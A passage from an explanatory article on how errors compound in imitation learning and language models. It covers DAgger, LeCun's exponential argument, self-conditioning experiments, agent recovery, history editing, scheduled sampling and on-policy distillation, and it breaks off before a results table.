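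How fast the bound grows with T then depends on u. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and fixed, and the bound grows in proportion to T. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u = 5, the extra loss is at most 5, plus the bound's constant term. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst cases are of this kind, so they do not contradict the guarantee. For an agent, u would be small for a mistyped search query and large for a deleted file with no backup.

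The guarantee has drawbacks besides the demand on the expert's time. A learner may match the expert well on clean demonstrations but badly in the states that follow a mistake, which would make the new ε larger than the old one. The proof also assumes a training loss with a single well-defined minimum (strong convexity), which neural networks lack.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear controller learned from about 1,000 images per round. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because good laps look much alike and none includes a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

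In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do there. DAgger put the policy in that position during training and recorded what the expert would do. In the best version, Mario traveled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

The gain was much smaller in a third experiment, on handwriting, which is the closest to language modeling. A program that read each letter of a word separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, which was always correct in training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess does little harm in this task because the image of the next letter doesn't depend on that guess.

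### The argument that long outputs must fail

A simpler argument about compounding has had more influence on public debate over language models. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that every new token carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside that set falls exponentially with length. He was still making the case in September 2025, with slides describing the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

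If p is the probability of getting one step right, the formula for t steps is

P(success) = p^t

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^t = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t · ln(p) = ln(s), and so

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
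| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

If each step is a single token, a model with 99.9% accuracy would spoil half of its answers within about one page. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to make the optimistic point that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Improving accuracy from 99.9% to 99.95% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would extend the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 693 steps to almost 1,400.

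LeCun's formula and the T²ε bound describe different things. The bound concerns errors that cause further errors by taking the learner outside the states it trained on, while the formula applies even when there is no gap between training and deployment. Suppose a learner has trained on the states it reaches itself until it errs on exactly 1% of steps, regardless of its current state or earlier errors. Over 100 steps it will average one mistake, but only 37% of its runs will be error-free. The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps because a single error makes the whole run a failure, which is a fair standard for a long calculation but a harsh one for an essay.

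Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three premises behind the formula, none of which holds in general: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual steps declines during a task, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The formula does not account for this decline, so in this respect it overestimates how well models perform.

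The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the interview. The assumption fails in two ways, with opposite effects. Long runs go worse if one error tends to trigger more, but if errors cluster in a few bad runs, the other runs stay clean. Suppose a model misunderstands the task in 10% of runs and then gets 10% of steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other runs. Its average error rate is 1% per step, so the formula predicts that 37% of 100-step runs will be flawless, when the true figure is 90%.

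The most important premise is that errors are never repaired. Miranda suggests replacing it with a model that has two conditions, on track and off track, with probability e of going off track at each step and probability r of returning. Over a long run, the share of time spent on track settles at r / (e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, it levels off at 91%, however long the task. With r = 0 it falls to zero, as LeCun's formula predicts, and with r equal to e it falls to one half, as in Kääriäinen's example. Even a modest ability to recover therefore changes the conclusion for any task in which only the final state has to be right.

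The rate r is a property of the model, whereas u in the DAgger bound measures how much harm a mistake does if an expert takes over afterward. A model may get stuck in a situation it has never seen, even if an expert could easily escape it. Training on states the model itself reaches is meant to raise r in such situations.

A program that checks each step can also raise r, because the system can go back and try again when a check fails. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length in systems that use such a checker, such as one for mathematical proofs, and seeing which of the two models fits better. The post reports no results from this test.

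When the interviewer asked whether the truth might exert a kind of pull on the model, LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people will ask, but the set of possible prompts is so large that training covers only a tiny part of it. This claim about the gap between training and deployment does not depend on the exponential formula, and it could be right even if errors never accumulated within an answer.

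### When fixed data is enough

DAgger's success suggested that a learner has to practice on its own states to avoid quadratic losses. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. They study behavior cloning with the log loss, which is the loss used in teacher forcing. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they show that with probability 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

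8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of recorded expert runs, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon T does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the standard analysis. If there is one reward for the task as a whole, the shortfall need not grow with length.

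The proof bounds the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until their first disagreement they take the same actions and pass through the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. If few of the expert's runs contain a disagreement, then few of the learner's own runs will. Only runs with a disagreement can lose anything, and each can lose at most R.

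We still need to show that the probability of any disagreement is small. Minimizing the log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely, and the error of that choice shrinks as 1/n. The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε, but it doesn't specify how disagreements are spread over runs, which Foster and colleagues control.

Their result needs three conditions:

- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step there is more to learn in a longer task, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help.
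- Some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly.
- The expert is deterministic. If it chooses among actions at random, the number of recorded runs needed can grow as T² in the worst case, even for a learner that may question the expert. The growth is linear if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

Language models clearly meet only the first of these conditions, because people continue the same opening in many different ways and no finite model reproduces their habits exactly. The theorem therefore does not show that teacher forcing is safe for long outputs. It still supports Schmidt's view of exposure bias as a failure to generalize, because it shows that training on correct histories is not enough by itself to produce quadratic losses.

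Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network design as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider. As the horizon grew, the shortfall in normalized reward hardly changed in the walking task and shrank somewhat in BeamRider. A small language model that had to close sequences of brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, since the expert network's weights also grew with sequence length. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough proxy for complexity.

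They expect that cloning from fixed data is sometimes unstable in real systems and that interaction with the expert often helps, but they say current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when. If no available policy matches the expert, the guarantee may again vary with the horizon, depending on how one measures the mismatch. They also construct a two-step task in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second. DAgger learns the correction quickly, while a learner with fixed data has to master the first move.

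### A test on robots

A common practice in robotics seems to confirm that compounding errors are a serious problem. Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before checking the camera again. The number of actions between camera checks is called the execution horizon. Policies trained by imitation often do better with an execution horizon of several steps, even though one would expect a robot to do best when it checks the camera after every action. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to build up.

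Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this against another explanation, which is that human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies see only the last one or two images. If a demonstrator pauses before inserting a part, the policy cannot tell from two images how long the pause has lasted, so it may repeat the pause forever. Committing to several actions at once gets it past the pause.

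The main test was a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. Zeng and colleagues wrote a program to act as the expert, and it used only information that was also available to the policy. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best with an execution horizon of 1. When they added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, a longer execution horizon was best, as it was with human demonstrations. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human experts.

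They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly. If these errors were the main reason for long execution horizons, the best horizon should have dropped sharply toward 1.

| Change | Expert without hidden memory | Expert with hidden memory |
|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations | Slight shift toward shorter execution horizons | Slight shift |
| Three rounds of a DAgger variant, with 40 corrections each | Slight shift | No noticeable shift |

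With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simpler expert did best with an execution horizon of 4, so compounding errors did matter when data was scarce. The DAgger variant, in which the expert takes over once a person judges that a run is going wrong, mostly fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but it did not stop robots from repeatedly lining up the leg. The corrections came from an expert with the same hidden memory, so they may have reinforced the confusion.

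Policies with a longer memory did better. When they could see the last 16 or 20 images, the best execution horizon fell to 1 or 2 actions. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image policy. In a real task, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy that saw eight images and looked again after every two actions succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. The best two-image policy succeeded in 15 of 20, but with so few attempts the difference could be chance.

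Zeng and colleagues tested the remedies for compounding errors only on the table-leg task. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had found that long execution horizons helped even when the expert had no hidden memory, but Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used too little data or too unreliable an expert. Still, the endless realigning is a reason for caution when diagnosing a model that gets stuck in a long task. The policy lacked the same information in both training and use, and practice on its own mistakes could not supply it, even though the behavior looks like the result of accumulated errors.

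## How a model's own past mistakes shape its next step

Language models tend to make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They tested for it by inserting known errors into the histories of recent chat models, which the earlier work on Wikipedia text could not do.

### A running sum over many turns

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could explain a failure. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

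The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on. It would have stayed level if every turn carried the same independent risk of error, as the formula for long tasks assumes.

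This decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long and differed only in their errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this additional loss is called self-conditioning.

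Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were not better at handling past errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the error rate in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context sets, including a pattern of wrong answers.

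They also looked for the effect in real agents by reading published notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. About 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. For instance, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because an agent can also get stuck for other reasons, as the table-leg robots did when they lacked information their demonstrators had.

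An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger task of 400 steps in which every reply had to include a count of the records so far. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's own history to the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about twenty steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

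The model in Serval's test made no errors after the change as measured by turn accuracy, because it added one each time as instructed, but its final count was still wrong. A reminder of the true state can fix this kind of error, but it may need repeating. In a harder version of the test, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count, and a single reminder after the first error had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs.

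Serval's data also suggest that some of the late decline occurs without any earlier mistake. One part of the task was to spot records that had appeared before. On one machine, among steps with an error-free history, the failure rate on this part rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% after it. The result is based on only eight errors, but it agrees with the loss that Sinha and colleagues found on error-free histories.

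### Thinking before each answer

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue a context in the most likely way. The cause may instead be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which lets the model work out each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the Qwen3 models had both the training and the deletion. One way to separate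 them would be to keep the old reasoning in the same models' context.

If reinforcement learning makes a model robust to errors in its history, the benefit should extend to longer tasks in which each step builds on the last. If the benefit comes from the model ignoring its earlier answers, it may disappear when the model has to use them. The model can ignore them in the running-sum task because the dictionary and all the words sent so far are still in the context.

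Sinha and colleagues told Gemma3 models to think step by step and gave them histories that included faulty reasoning. Accuracy still fell as the errors increased, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the decline. This result fits both explanations, because the Gemma3 models lacked the special training and the old reasoning remained in their context. The histories were artificial, since a program had written the faulty reasoning.

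Asking the models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled up the context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. However, this works only for tasks like a running sum, where the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

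Results on harder problems are less favorable. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10% to 20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Outside feedback and successful checks by the model itself did not remove the effect, and fine-tuning and cleaning up the context only reduced it. The effect may have persisted because a failed attempt at the same problem is much harder to ignore than an old total.

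Models often reach the right answer despite an error in the middle of their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in correct chains of reasoning, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, openly corrected it in 27%, and reached a wrong answer because of it in 28%. A simpler set of scoring rules put the last figure at 43%, which still means that a majority of the altered chains ended in the right answer.

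### Hallucinations that snowball

Two years before the running-sum experiment, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described a similar effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and explained their answer afterward. Average accuracy was 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4.

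GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They checked the claims behind the other wrong answers in the same way. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of these claims. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because every claim checked was false and a model inclined to answer "no" would do well.

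Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the model answering before it reasons. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to settle a question such as primality in one step, so the opening "yes" or "no" is partly a guess. Once the guess is in the context, a coherent continuation has to justify it. If the model has said that a prime number isn't prime, no true justification exists, so it produces a false one.

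Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led the models to reason before answering. Their error rates were then 0% on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. Reasoning first made early mistakes less common, but errors could now begin inside the reasoning, and the model was not much better at recovering from them. When GPT-4 still got the final answer wrong, about 95% of its responses contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when shown it separately.

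### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

A causal explanation for this behavior predates ChatGPT. People usually know things that the text they write does not contain. If someone writes that a paper's author is called Maxwell, a reader can reasonably conclude that the writer has seen the paper. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show what goes wrong when a model writes the same sentence as a guess. The guess isn't evidence of anything, but the model learned from human text that such sentences are usually true, so it continues as if Maxwell were the author.

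*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. In this version, which uses slightly different numbers from the paper, the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert with inside information opens the right box 90% of the time. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out the inside information. The model then has to choose for itself, and it randomly picks box 1.

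Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. If the expert had chosen box 1, Bayes' rule would give

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A model that treats its own choice like the expert's makes the same calculation and becomes 90% confident that the prize is in box 1. But its choice was random, so the correct probability is still 50%:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

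The first formula conditions on the choice, treating it as something observed. In the second, "do" marks an intervention, where someone sets the value from outside. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. People water their lawns more at some times of year, so you can infer something about the season from seeing the sprinkler on, but not from switching it on yourself.

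A model's mistake can last much longer when feedback is unreliable, as Ortega and colleagues show with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In one case, a model plays machine 3 and loses, then weighs whether machine 3 or machine 1 is the best. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds in favor of machine 3 by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together, the two factors double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even though it has just lost on it.

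In one of three sample runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and never tried the best machine. In a second run, it also settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's choices as interventions, so that only the payouts counted as evidence, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

Self-delusion cannot arise when the context contains everything the expert knew. If the model can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no information, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same result. The effect is also small when the context reveals most of what the expert knew, or when clear feedback soon reveals it. A question about a paper is therefore much less risky when the title page is in the context than when the model has only the title.

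Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model helps with self-delusion. It differs from the errors that DAgger was designed to reduce. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as a learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains even if the prediction is perfect. Their solution still collects data similar to DAgger's, in that the model acts during training and the expert shows what they would have done at that point. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusion in the long run, without an expert.

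Self-delusion also limits the argument that perfect training would eliminate exposure bias. Even a perfectly trained model would write confident paragraphs about Maxwell. Detecting the problem would require checking those paragraphs against the facts, because comparisons with human text, such as the ratios of He and colleagues, would not reveal it.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

An agent normally sees the result of each action, which should help it stop repeating mistakes. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and similar tasks. Gumaan made faulty calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required argument, and compared how likely a model was to write the faulty call before and after the context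 included that call and its error message.

The models became more likely to make a faulty call after it had been tried and had returned an error message. Its average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With greedy decoding, the models produced exactly the same faulty call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. The pattern also appeared when three of the models had to repair Python programs.

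To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgment that mentioned neither success nor failure. This produced 83% of the original effect, so most of the harm came from the text of the call being in the context, regardless of what the message said about it. In the programming tasks, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the program's text pulled them toward it far more strongly.

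The remedies fit this explanation. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst option for repetition, making exact repeats 2.6 times as common. This restored the context that had led to the faulty call, and greedy decoding produces the same output from the same context.

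Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Gumaan's trend line reaches zero between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model one leaves out, and he warns against relying on it. The results may not hold for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

### Agents that recover

Larger agents often recover from their mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop software, and labeled 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, the recovery rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

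Duan and colleagues then sorted the 727 runs that contained errors by how many of the errors the agent had recovered from.

| Errors the agent recovered from | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Partial recovery was no better than none, which fits the idea that one unrepaired error can spoil a task. However, partial recovery requires at least two errors, so that group probably includes harder tasks. The table also cannot show that recovery caused success, since an easy task makes both more likely.

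After an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues conclude that experience with an error helps the agent deal with it again. Alternatively, some types of error may simply be easy to fix, so an agent that fixes one will usually fix the next. Although the result seems to contradict self-conditioning, it measures recovery from errors and not how often they happen, so an agent could make more mistakes because of its history and still be good at repairing them.

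### Editing an agent's history

Removing mistakes from the context might keep a model from making more of them. In the running-sum task, correcting the history leaves no error behind, because nothing exists outside the conversation. But an agent's mistakes also change files, databases and bookings. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the history is improved but those changes remain.

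Their agents had to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals, by searching for the right value for each slot and saving it. The researchers stopped 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had saved a wrong value. They edited the history but left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the correct value at the end.

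| Change to the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note added | 51% |
| Truthful note added, naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Wrong action rewritten to look as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions both showed the agent the correct value, so both should have helped if agents simply copied values from their context. A plausible explanation is that the agent treated the history as a list of finished work and did not return to a slot that seemed complete. This cannot be the whole explanation, because more of the loss fell on other slots than on the one with the false record, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why.

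In a second experiment, agents in a simulated set of everyday apps had just written to a database. The researchers varied whether the history reported success or failure and, separately, whether the database actually contained the change.

| State of the database | Task success when the history reports success | Task success when it reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

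The accurate history did better in both rows. The pattern was the same for most of the six other models, though it was not clear for GPT-4o mini.

In the comparison between the note and the rewritten action, the note's truth may not be the only reason it helped, since it also came from the user's side of the conversation, kept the error visible and implied that work remained. Writing the note also required knowing the correct value, which a company running an agent often will not know. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about software that shortens or tidies an agent's history. That caution applies to real mistakes too, since 393 of the 1,074 source runs that the agent had declared finished contained a wrong value that the history listed as successfully saved.

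Gumaan's and Serval's results are consistent with this. In all three studies, the helpful edits gave the model information about what had gone wrong or what the true state was. Deleting a mistake removes a bad example, but also information the agent may need to correct the mistake.

### Exposure bias or in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its context without any change to its weights. It could explain self-conditioning without exposure bias. The model would do badly because it has correctly learned that mistakes tend to follow mistakes, rather than because its own text is unfamiliar.

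An invented example shows how even a perfect predictor could self-condition. Suppose half of the worked calculations in the training data come from careful writers, who get 1% of steps wrong, and half from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. After ten correct steps, the probability that the writer is careless is 11%, and the probability that the next step is wrong is about 3%. If that step is wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 70%, and the probability of an error in the following step rises to about 14%. These predictions are right for human text, but a model that generates its answers from them is more likely to make a mistake after it has already made one, even though nothing in its context is unfamiliar. This is also a case of self-delusion, because the model uses its own output as evidence about who is writing.

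Most of the evidence points toward in-context learning. Exposure bias should shrink as models get better at generalizing, but the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured did not shrink in larger models. The errors in their histories were artificial, as were Gumaan's faulty calls, so the harm does not depend on the model having made the mistakes itself. Cheng and colleagues found that new errors resembled the old ones, as one would expect if the model were following a pattern.

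A model's response to a mistake may depend on who appears to have made it. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which older models caught an error more often when it appeared as the user's than as their own. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in the model's own previous turn and measured the effect on its answer to a different question. The effect differed between base models and instruction-tuned models, so post-training may change how a model uses its own earlier answers.

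*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared errors in the model's turns with errors in the user's. For each model, it correlated accuracy on each problem with errors in the context and accuracy on the same problem without them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73 when the errors were in the model's turns and 0.70 when the error was in the user's. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.52 and 0.74. The correlations measure whether the same problems stay easy, not how much the errors lowered accuracy. The comparison also used two errors from the model but only one from the user.

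A better test would vary the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In the running-sum task, one history could contain wrong totals that are always 10 too high, and another could contain errors of random size. If the model is learning from its context, the first history should lead to new totals that are also exactly 10 too high. If unfamiliar text is the problem, errors should become more common in both cases without following a particular pattern. Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, so a researcher would have to examine the wrong answers.

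A developer could also test this by training a model on histories that contain its own mistakes, each followed by a correct step, and then measuring both self-conditioning and ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. If self-conditioning disappeared while the model still learned normally from examples, the lack of such histories in the original training data would be a likely cause. If both became weaker, they probably depend on the same ability.

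Even if in-context learning explains the whole effect, a gap between training and deployment remains. In pretraining, a model predicts text better by matching the quality of what came before, because careless writers keep making mistakes, but in deployment a user wants the best next step whatever came before. The errors in these experiments were wrong sums, faulty calls and wrong entries, which are mistakes rather than misalignment. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent's earlier misconduct would make further misconduct more likely in the same way.

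## Training a model on its own outputs

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to include the model's own outputs in its training contexts. But training also needs a target, and existing text doesn't contain correct continuations of sentences that only the model would produce. The methods below differ mainly in where they get that target.

### Scheduled sampling

In scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, each token in the training context is the correct one with probability ε and the model's own prediction otherwise. The target is always the next token of the original text. Training starts with ε at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and ε falls as the model's predictions improve. One schedule sets ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)) at training step i, where the constant k controls how fast ε falls.

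The method won a 2015 competition in image captioning. On a separate set of 5,000 images, the scores were as follows.

| Context during training | BLEU score of the captions |
|---|---|
| Correct words only | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
| Same schedule, with random words in place of the model's own | 29.2 |
| The model's own words only | 11.2 |

Training on random words in place of the model's own outputs produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU and about half of the gain in CIDEr, another caption score. Some of the benefit therefore came from regularization, as Schmidt later argued, rather than from practice on the model's own mistakes.

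Training on the model's own words alone failed badly, and the earlier ferry example suggests one reason. The correct text is "The ferry leaves at noon", but the model sampled "noon" as its fourth word, so the context reads "The ferry leaves noon". The next target is still the fifth word of the original, "noon", so training teaches the model to write "The ferry leaves noon noon". DAgger avoids this problem by asking an expert for the target instead.

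Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that more data does not help. Consider texts of two words with true probabilities P. When the first word z in the context comes from the model, the second word of the original has no connection with it, so the best prediction is simply how common each second word is overall. If the model has learned the right frequencies for first words, the loss is lowest when its probabilities Q for the second word are

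Q(x₂ | z) = ε · P(x₂ | z) + (1 − ε) · P(x₂)

Suppose half of all texts are "good morning" and half are "thank you". With ε = 0.5, the model learns to follow "good" with "morning" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The rest of the time it would write "good you", even with unlimited training data. With ε = 0, it would ignore the first word when choosing the second. Huszár points out that a network could reach this optimum just by counting its position in the text. Such a network would recover well from its mistakes, but only because it ignored the words it had already written.

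The proof describes the result of training to completion. Huszár speculates that the captioning model did well because its training stopped earlier.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also uses the model's own text as context, but it gets the target from a stronger teacher model that reads the same context. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post of October 2025 from an AI company, describes a simple version:

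1. The student receives a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards likelier and tokens with negative rewards less likely.
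5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

On average, these updates reduce the loss

L(π_S) = E[ Σ log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) ], with y drawn from the student π_S

where π_T is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is −3.0. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.4. In this version, the update for each token takes no account of its effect on later ones.

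The loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_S ‖ π_T), which averages over the student's tokens. Teacher forcing minimizes the forward KL, KL(π_T ‖ π_S), which averages over the teacher's tokens. The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. In this invented example, the teacher assigns nearly equal probability to two continuations of "The ferry leaves".

| | "at" | "around" | "noon" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
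|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Broad student | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow student | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.75 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, which covers both good continuations but writes nonsense a fifth of the time, while reverse KL favors the narrow one, which misses a good continuation but hardly ever writes nonsense. Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse KL is the better goal for a model whose output should look natural, but he considered it impractical because computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. Distillation uses the teacher's probability instead.

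Reverse KL can only adjust tokens that the student samples, so it cannot easily teach behavior the student never produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a teacher. The direction of the divergence is a separate choice from the source of the context, and researchers have also used forward KL on student-written text.

### Results and costs

Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the team that built Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The scores are for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems.

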